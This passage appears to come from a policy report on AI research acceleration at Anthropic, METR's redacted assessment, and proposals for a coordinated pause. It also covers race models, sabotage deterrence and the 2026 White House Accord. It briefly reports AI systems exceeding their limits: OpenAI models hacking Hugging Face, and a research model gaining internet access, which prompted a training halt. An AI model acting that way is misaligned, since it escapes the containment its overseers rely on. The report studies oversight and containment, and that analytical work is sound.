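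Researchers also need computing power to test new methods. Cotra assumed that labour and experiments matter about equally, so the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labour. Improving methods 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raised the estimate to about 10 times as much.

Anthropic's staff had similarly reported, in informal polls on the messaging service Slack, that the company's best internal AI made them about 12 times faster on average. Cotra thought this matched the model surprisingly well. The polls are weak support for the model, because METR treated them as very loose evidence and people tend to overestimate such gains. The model also makes the March survey easier to interpret. If AI had really quadrupled the researchers' labour, methods would have improved twice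 as fast, and total progress would have been 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. The Redwood Research post arrived at a similar figure, 1.75.

Cotra's main worry was that better models could speed up the work that produces still better ones. A simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration keeps compounding, but a year of data from one company cannot establish that it will. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough it was.

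### What Anthropic could remove

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) sets out the terms of the assessment. Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents.

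METR had worked under stricter terms shortly before. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto that review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but there was less to remove because the reviewers had relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. In November METR had access to far more sensitive material, and its readers saw much less of what it relied on.

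Anthropic said it took out confidential details because they "could accelerate other AI developers". Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. As with GPT-4's method, this reason fits a safety motive and a commercial one equally well. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

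Anthropic's treatment of bad news about itself is better evidence of its motives. Anthropic allowed METR to criticize its August risk report publicly and to disclose that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence. A company mainly concerned with its image would probably have tried to avoid both.

### The August report and the threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. By Cotra's account, Anthropic crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

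Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

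METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set for itself. The public wording was defensible as a summary of Anthropic's best guess, but it left out the most important doubt, whether the company had reached that threshold. Admitting this doubt would have revealed nothing about how Anthropic trains its models, so the reason Anthropic later gave for the November redactions would not have justified the omission.

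In the first week of November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November, and Cotra concluded the next day that Anthropic had already met the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had. It based this on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

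Anthropic could therefore accept that the threshold applied without agreeing that AI had already doubled its pace. The doubling was open to some dispute because METR measured against the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered much. If part of METR's period was unusually slow, the same progress would be less than twice the policy's baseline. Outsiders can't settle the question without the evidence Anthropic redacted.

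### Why outsiders might need to know

People who see only released models can miss an acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit an explanation in which Mythos was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. Newer internal models made that explanation untenable and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Professional forecasters had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

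Delays in disclosure also matter more when progress is faster. If a company tells the public about its internal models six months late, and the pace of progress has doubled, the public is behind by what used to be a year's progress. Officials would be writing rules for models the company had already replaced.

Secret progress could also concentrate power. In one future that Anthropic described in June, a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. If a single developer reached that point without telling anyone, competitors, voters and governments would have no chance to respond. Even if the company intended no harm, its executives would hold an advantage that nobody else had agreed to. In December 2025, OpenAI described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could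 soon help build its own successors* (2026).

Before METR's report appeared, Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not only their conclusions. For legal and social reasons, rival companies seldom share details in private, so they learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents. Scientists outside the industry have less to gain from speed and could weigh it against safety differently. Publishing the evidence also exposes the evaluators to criticism. If they publish only a verdict, readers cannot tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one, and a company could choose evaluators who tend to reach convenient conclusions.

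### How disclosure could speed up rivals

If METR had described which changes to training worked, rival developers could have copied them, including those that take less care over safety. Anthropic would have lost some of its lead, and might then have had less time to test each model. People who think Anthropic is more careful than its rivals have a reason to want it to keep that lead, though this depends on trusting a company with an obvious interest in the outcome.

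A number alone can also lead others to act. The French neutron count of 1939 set off official research in Britain and Germany, even though it didn't explain how to build a bomb. An executive who reads that AI has doubled a competitor's pace might move staff and computing power into automating research. A government might see the same competitor as a strategic threat or a target for theft.

The comparison with 1939 has limits. Few officials had thought about nuclear energy before the French paper, whereas Anthropic's main competitors were already using AI for their own research and had publicly discussed where this might lead. Those competitors would have learned less from the figure than governments did from the neutron count. Anthropic evidently agreed, since it published its own figures in June and allowed METR to publish the estimate of 2. It objected to releasing the supporting details,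 so the practical question is how much of the evidence it could publish without helping rivals.

### Results without methods

A developer can publish a rate of progress without explaining how it made that progress. In 2023 OpenAI published a curve relating GPT-4's performance to computing power, but chose units that hid how much computing power it had used. Similarly, METR's main result compares one period with another, which shows how quickly the scores rose but not what Anthropic changed.

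Explaining what caused the acceleration reveals more. To conclude that AI caused most of it, METR had to consider other possible causes, such as better training techniques or a shift of computing power between stages of training. Evidence for or against these is also evidence about how Anthropic builds its models. METR had seen measurements from the main stages of training and how much computing power Anthropic devoted to each. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

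An analysis of bottlenecks has the same problem. Outsiders want to know what might slow progress, because this affects how much time they have to prepare, but a competitor could use the same analysis to decide what to fix first. Anthropic could safely publish how fast progress is, but the public couldn't forecast what comes next without also knowing the cause and the likely obstacles, which are hard to separate from trade secrets.

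Anthropic could still have disclosed more, for example by giving a rough range for a sensitive quantity or by publishing the evidence a year later, when rivals would gain less from it. It could also have published hashes of the redacted passages, as it did for unpatched software flaws, so that nobody could change them unnoticed before their release. But a delay would limit the usefulness of a warning about the coming year, since the warning would arrive after the events it concerned.

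A second evaluator could help sooner. If another group read the unredacted evidence and reached an independent estimate, the public would no longer depend on one team's judgement, and competitors would learn almost nothing new. Anthropic says it is working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and talking to more. These evaluators would need staff who understand AI research as well as METR's do, and each extra reader adds some risk of a leak. Cotra accepts that complete openness is impossible. When METR investigated the incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, it published an account of its methods but withheld its prompts and code.

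### What the law requires

No law that applied to Anthropic in 2026 plainly required it to tell the public how fast its research was moving. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Developers also send the state quarterly risk summaries, but the public cannot obtain these through records requests.

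SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by its possible results, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. A company could therefore report that the risk was low without disclosing that its research had doubled in speed. It may redact the documents it must publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. These rules resemble METR's terms, but they do not require a company to say how much its conclusions depend on the redacted material.

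The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. This rule would be hard to use against Anthropic's August report. METR disagreed with Anthropic about the pace but agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law and allows similar redactions. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, instead of the 15 days California normally allows, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The shorter deadline would not apply to a steady acceleration in research, because that is not an incident.

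The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Its Code of Practice, published in 2025, offers a voluntary way to show compliance and lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities developers should consider. Developers that sign the code give the EU's AI Office detailed reports on their models, but need to publish only summaries, and only as far as this helps others assess or reduce the risks. The summaries can leave out commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken the developers' safeguards. These duties mainly concern models offered on the European market, so a model that a company uses only for its own research may fall outside them until release, even though outsiders most need to know about it before then.

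Legislators have other ways to get the evidence. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and suggests that members of Congress read METR's full report. They could read it in private, but would then have to decide how much to tell voters. Anthropic made its clearest statement about its threshold in the filing that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public, but a developer that stays private does not have to make such a filing.

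## Proposals to slow down together, 2025 to 2026

After Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for accelerated progress, it continued developing new models. Since June it had said it would probably slow down if its rivals did the same. Whether a developer should seek such an agreement before going further depends partly on whether anyone could check that a rival had stopped, and on whether rivals escalate when they learn of one another's progress.

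### Anthropic's offer to pause

Anthropic made the proposal at the end of *When AI builds itself*, its June article with the company's figures on AI-written code. It wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, so that safety research and public institutions could keep up. A meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories, at or near the frontier and in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

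Anthropic expected, but did not promise, that it would join such a system if one existed. It did not list the laboratories that would have to take part or suggest a trigger. It said its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, would study verification and bring together policymakers, researchers and other companies to discuss it.

Anthropic also explained why it would not pause alone. One laboratory could pause immediately, but this "accomplishes much less", because it would change which company led without giving anyone else a say in what happened next. If less careful developers caught up during the pause, everyone might be less safe.

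### Hidden training runs

Anthropic itself raised the main practical objection, which is that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, the chips have many ordinary uses, and a laboratory that secretly continued could take the lead. The analyst Rob Enderle made the same point to SiliconANGLE (2026), adding that without strict verification and China's cooperation, countries that ignored a pause would move ahead. The Council on Foreign Relations called the plan "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

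Anthropic replied that countries have verified difficult agreements before. It cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles and let inspectors watch. It conceded that such arrangements took decades to build and that there would not be that much time with AI.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai were unconvinced by the comparison with arms control. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that arms control usually deals with stable technologies, whereas developers now update their AI models every few weeks or months. AI could pass through several generations while diplomats were still negotiating. No independent body exists to verify compliance. The American government had also agreed in May with eight technology companies to run their AI on classified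 military networks, which foreign inspectors are unlikely to be allowed to access.

The Fudan researchers also thought a pause could never cover the thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups working on AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 programmes in 37 countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. But most small groups cannot afford to train a frontier model, so a pause could achieve much of its aim by covering the few that can.

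Checking what happens inside large data centres is harder, because developers use the same chips to serve customers, test safety methods and train stronger models. An inspector who counts the chips still has to find out what they are running. Developers may also be able to improve their algorithms without building new data centres. A ban on the very largest training runs would therefore be easier to check than a ban on capability research, but it would leave out much of the work that worried Anthropic.

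### Motives and continued releases

On 1 June, a week after raising $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares. It published the pause proposal three days later. The Fudan researchers thought that in the proposal Anthropic told investors how far ahead it was while advising competitors to slow down. They also noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had not signed a 2023 open letter asking every laboratory to stop training its strongest models for six months.

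David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic was seeking government intervention to protect its own position. The analyst Holger Mueller wondered whether the company wanted to freeze the market while it was ahead or to slow its rivals while it kept working. Five days after the proposal, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

A company can consistently release models while asking for a joint pause, just as a country can keep its missiles while it negotiates to abolish them. But an offer that takes effect only if everyone else accepts it requires no sacrifice in the meantime, so it is weak evidence of sincerity. Anthropic could have made its offer more convincing without giving up much. It could have named the other companies, set a trigger, and signed a pledge that would bind it as soon as they signed too, which would have lost it nothing if they had refused.

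Some critics thought the danger itself was exaggerated. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called the article a "bait and switch" because its evidence concerned human-directed programming tools, which are very different from AI that improves itself. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that current language models lack the understanding of the physical world that such a system would need. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, which weakens these objections but does not refute them. The Fudan researchers overstated Anthropic's claim when they reported a warning that self-improvement could arrive within two years. The article gave no date, although its co-author Jack Clark had separately put the chance at about 60% by the end of 2028.

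OpenAI objected on grounds of legitimacy. Its policy document, published two days before Anthropic's article, argued that elected governments should decide the pace and rules of AI development, not any single company or interest group. A deal among laboratories would leave most people out of that decision. But Anthropic had asked for governments and the public to be involved, and OpenAI's position leaves open what a developer should do until governments decide.

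### Stopping alone

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a safety policy in which it promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its precautions, whether or not other companies agreed to do the same. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. That decision fits the argument it made in June that one laboratory's pause achieves little. However, a company can believe that a joint pause would be much better and still keep some limit beyond which it would stop alone.

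The change became one of the complaints in a statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised on 18 November. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. Some were safety researchers and others wanted AI to develop faster, so they presumably disagreed on what Anthropic should do. Racing is a fair description of what Anthropic was doing, but whether it deserves criticism depends on what would have happened if Anthropic had dropped out, and the company and the statement's supporters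 would disagree about that.

OpenAI made two short pauses by itself. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The pauses dealt with containment failures that OpenAI could fix on its own, and they were too short for it to lose much of a lead. They are still useful evidence that a large developer can stop quickly when it wants to, which a joint pause would require.

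An economic model supports Anthropic's view of lone action in the case of a longer slowdown. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three laboratories in the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the laboratories race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If all three follow a common rule that serves their joint interest, the period lasts 69 months, which gives safety research time to accumulate, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4%.

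In this model, the laboratories race because a company that gets ahead keeps the reward but shares the added danger with everyone. When one laboratory adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partly, so the industry gets only part of the benefit. Modest restraint also gains little time. A laboratory that halves the share of its computing power spent on research, from 50% to 25%, finishes after 22 months instead of 18, because its stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime.

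Gan took the 75% racing risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore cannot show how dangerous the real race is. When Gan used a racing risk of 25% instead, competition accounted for a smaller part of the gap between racing and coordination. Even the common rule counts only the laboratories' own losses, and a rule that also counted everyone else's could well set a slower pace.

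### How a race lowers safety

An older and simpler model shows why a leader might take risks it would rather avoid. In *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

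A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by an amount Δ and chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It has no reason to overtake as long as

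*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ / *e*.

The leader chooses the highest safety level it can without losing, which is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. The runner-up's payoff would then be 0.1 whether it won or lost. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.4, and its payoff would be higher than the 0.25 it would get by losing.

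Both teams in this example would prefer a safer race, and neither is reckless by nature. The leader could be fully safe if its lead were 0.5, or if the enmity fell to 0.1. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust, merging projects and making agreements that let teams stop racing. Merging helps because extra competitors usually add danger. In one version of the model, where no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and both enmity and the range of capabilities are 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

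### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, nobody knows any team's capability, including its own, which they thought was close to the state of AI research in 2013. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, everyone knows everything. The chance of disaster also depends on how widely capabilities vary. When the range is large, skill decides the race and cutting safety gains little. Their formulas give these figures for two teams:

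| Range of capability | Enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. A team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning without cutting safety, so cutting it would risk a success the team might have had anyway. Armstrong and colleagues called the danger of knowing more an information hazard, in Bostrom's sense.

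Frontier developers can no longer choose complete ignorance, because they test their own models constantly. Their choice is closer to the one between the last two columns, where publishing capabilities lowers the risk in some rows and raises it in others. A team that learns it has a comfortable lead can be more careful, while one that learns the race is close will cut its safety. For example, with a range of 1 and an enmity of 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.6 that knows nothing about its rival will choose a safety level of 0.4. If it learns that the rival has a capability of only 0.1, it can safely raise this to 1. But a team with a capability of 0.9 would choose 0.6 in private, and will cut this to 0.1 if it learns that its rival has 0.85. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager examine the subject for competing states in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*.

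This creates a difficulty for a verified pause. Laboratories would have to admit inspectors, who might reveal how close the competitors were. That knowledge would do no harm while the agreement held, but if the agreement collapsed, each laboratory would resume the race knowing exactly how much safety it would have to give up to stay competitive. Inspectors could reduce this danger by reporting only whether a laboratory had stopped, and not what its models could do. But Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy can prevent the trust an agreement needs.

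Sharing research findings affects a race differently from sharing scores. In Gan's model, if every laboratory immediately published all its capability findings, they would all work from the same knowledge, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the coordinated pace. Gan's conclusion differs from Bostrom's worry about published algorithms mainly because Gan assumes complete and instant publication, while Bostrom had in mind a race that a small lead could still decide. Gan acknowledges that real publications arrive late, leave things out and reach foreign rivals, so Bostrom's worry applies better to what companies actually release.

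### Whether racing is rational

People who favour racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. If that is right, a promise to stop is worthless without enforcement, because each side gains by breaking it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that people overrate the benefits of winning and underrate the risks of hurrying, and that one side's decision to race makes the other more likely to race. If both sides fear a disaster enough, each prefers to stop as long as the other does, and verification may be enough to sustain an agreement.

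Formal models differ on the same point. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high enough risk would stop if and only if their rivals stopped. But when they cannot see one another clearly, the race becomes a war of attrition in which each firm waits for the other to give up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes conditions under which players race however large the catastrophe is. One possible explanation is that holding back does not protect a player who expects its rival to cause the same catastrophe anyway. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium. Its model has governments choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and varies how much the winner gains.

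These models give different results because they are based on different assumptions about how bad it is to come second. A government will accept much more risk if it expects the winner to dominate it forever than if it expects to catch up later. Evidence about the danger of AI can therefore change whether an agreement is possible, which is a reason to share that evidence with rivals even when sharing methods would be unwise.

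*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds a little evidence from human participants, who took account of their opponent's last move and their own position in the race. Those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. If companies behave the same way, news of a rival's breakthrough would be most dangerous when it reaches whichever company is behind. But the participants were playing a game, and had no board, regulator or customers to answer to.

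### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that sees a rival pulling ahead in AI can try to sabotage the rival's project instead of racing to catch up. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that threatened states would try this. They would have reason to act before the project was finished, because the rival could dominate every other country if the project succeeded, and other countries would also suffer if its makers lost control of the AI.

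Hendrycks and his co-authors argued that a state could sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. It could begin by spying and quietly tampering with training runs, then attack a data centre's power or cooling through computer networks, and as a last resort bomb the building. They called the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Every state would expect its bid for dominance to fail, so none would have much reason to make one. They thought the great powers were already in this standoff. To keep it stable, they wanted governments to make clear which projects would provoke an attack, build data centres away from cities, and accept some inspection.

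On this view, news of a powerful capability could provoke an attack as well as a race. Secrecy could also lead to an attack, because a state that has to guess what its rival is building may strike early. This is a reason to tell a rival government more than a company would normally tell its competitors, particularly about the limits of what is being built.

Critics doubt that such deterrence would work. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold of Virginia Commonwealth University focused on how hard it is to see what a rival is doing. Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack that everybody can see, whereas sabotage has to happen before a rival's project becomes dangerous, so a state must know how far the project has got and decide how much progress to tolerate. If training runs are as easy to hide as Anthropic and Enderle think, a saboteur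 would have the same difficulty as an inspector, but without permission to go inside. Faster research would also give a state less time to decide whether to act after noticing a project.

Sabotage can also make a rival more determined. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then pursued a larger nuclear programme in secret. An attack on a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war that had nothing to do with AI.

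Supporters can reply that a saboteur only has to delay a project, and that the possibility of sabotage may make leaders cautious. That is plausible for a state deciding whether to announce a huge superintelligence project, but less so for the gradual improvement of commercial products, where no single step is an obvious reason to attack. The theory is most useful as a warning about what could happen without an agreement. If states relied on it instead of an agreement, each side would have to threaten an attack based on information it may not have.

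### The White House Accord

American companies did sign something together in 2026. On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his preferred name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

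1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including any ability to help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, and makes sure that they do not break into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outsider checks them as well.
4. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

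The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord leaves open the possibility of later laws but creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

At first the accord set no deadlines. On 4 October Trump announced a task force to oversee AI policy, the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that he chose the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission to lead it. By the middle of the month the task force was telling laboratories to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). In early December the companies and the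 task force agreed on deadlines. By 31 December each company would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each would have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a first board review. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

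The accord could still make development safer, because a good auditor may catch a weakness that a company has missed, and six competitors have now accepted that outsiders should look for such weaknesses. But the auditors report to each company's board, so rivals and the public may learn little from the audits. In August the government and leading developers agreed on a more secretive arrangement, a voluntary framework for official reviews of frontier models. Fortune (2026) reports that the administration did not plan to publish the framework or disclose which models it covers.

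Neither arrangement limits how fast anyone works. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by speeding up. Even if every laboratory put a quarter of its computing power into safety, five times the model's starting share, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%. That comparison depends on Gan's assumption that time helps safety research more than computing power does. A field that had good ideas but lacked the money and chips to test them would gain more from the extra computing power.

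### Antitrust limits

American antitrust law gives companies another reason to avoid promising to slow down. It forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to delay better products looks much like a promise to limit supply. On 18 September, eleven days before the accord, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Musk's models. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

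Similar public statements do not by themselves amount to an agreement, so the subscribers will presumably need more evidence than speeches. Companies may also campaign together for a law that would slow them all down. A real pause would need private, detailed talks between competitors about when each would stop and what each was building, and those talks carry more legal risk.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work did not need to wait for one. They may both be right, because companies can exchange test methods or warnings about a dangerous flaw without agreeing to delay anything, while a waiver would matter most for a joint pause.

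In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published experts' answers on the subject in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable, since leading companies with permission to discuss output could use that permission to keep prices high or exclude newcomers. A narrow waiver could limit this risk by requiring an official at the meetings, a published record of the subjects discussed, and an end date. Guidance would be quicker to issue, but it would not stop private customers from suing.

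The task force may already provide some informal protection. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, helps lead it, so the commission would find it awkward to object to safety deadlines that companies agreed to at the task force's meetings. A government could remove most of the antitrust problem by imposing a common limit, because companies that obey the same law have not conspired. The limit would also bind companies that refuse to sign a voluntary agreement.

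### Talks between the United States and China

The accord has only American signatories, so it does not meet Anthropic's condition that laboratories in several countries stop together. China has the other large group of advanced developers. Chinese and American officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, American and Chinese leaders discussed AI safety at a summit in Beijing, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*.

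These were discussions about risk and principles. To pause, the two governments would also have to agree on which training runs to stop and how each could inspect the other's data centres. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in October a public campaign called Team Human began to demand an international agreement to slow AI.

The Fudan researchers agreed with Anthropic that a pause would be unworkable without both countries. They doubted that companies could arrange one, because states treat fast AI development as a matter of national security and increasingly set its pace. They thought a corporate proposal could become a tool of competition between countries if states did not enforce it. The researchers speak for a university centre, not the Chinese government, but their article shows how the offer looked to informed readers outside America.

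The Fudan researchers saw Anthropic partly as a company closely tied to the American state. Anthropic refuses to let Claude conduct mass surveillance of Americans or control fully autonomous weapons, and the researchers observed that these limits mainly protect people in the United States. They also cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help it use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. A Chinese laboratory would have reason to ask whether a pause would also apply to that work. Anthropic's proposal covered frontier development and did not mention governments' use of existing models.

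The Fudan researchers went further and wrote that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities. The 1987 treaty is a counterexample, since the United States and the Soviet Union gave up useful missiles and admitted each other's inspectors while they were still enemies. But both kept enough other weapons to defend themselves, so neither had to accept a lasting disadvantage. A freeze on AI would be harder for whichever country was behind, because it would have to accept the other's lead for as long as the freeze lasted. An agreement could make this easier by letting the trailing country reach a fixed level of capability before it stopped, or by giving it access to some of the leading country's safety research and civilian uses of AI. The leading country would give up part of its advantage in return for time, and would still need a way to check that the other had stopped at the agreed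 level.

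## Asking the public before building superintelligence

Most of the proposals to slow down left the decision to companies and governments. But in October 2025 a group of scientists, politicians and celebrities said that nobody should build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task, until the public supported it. The idea has since reached Congress and a campaign led by YouTube creators, but its supporters have said little about how to establish that the public agrees.

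### The statement of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in place until two conditions are met. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and there must be "strong public buy-in". The institute is an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. It launched the statement on 22 October, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

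*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell among the first to sign. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed. A retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope also signed. By July 2026 the call had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a separate petition. The names show that support for a prohibition crosses party lines, but not how common it is, because only people who agreed could sign.

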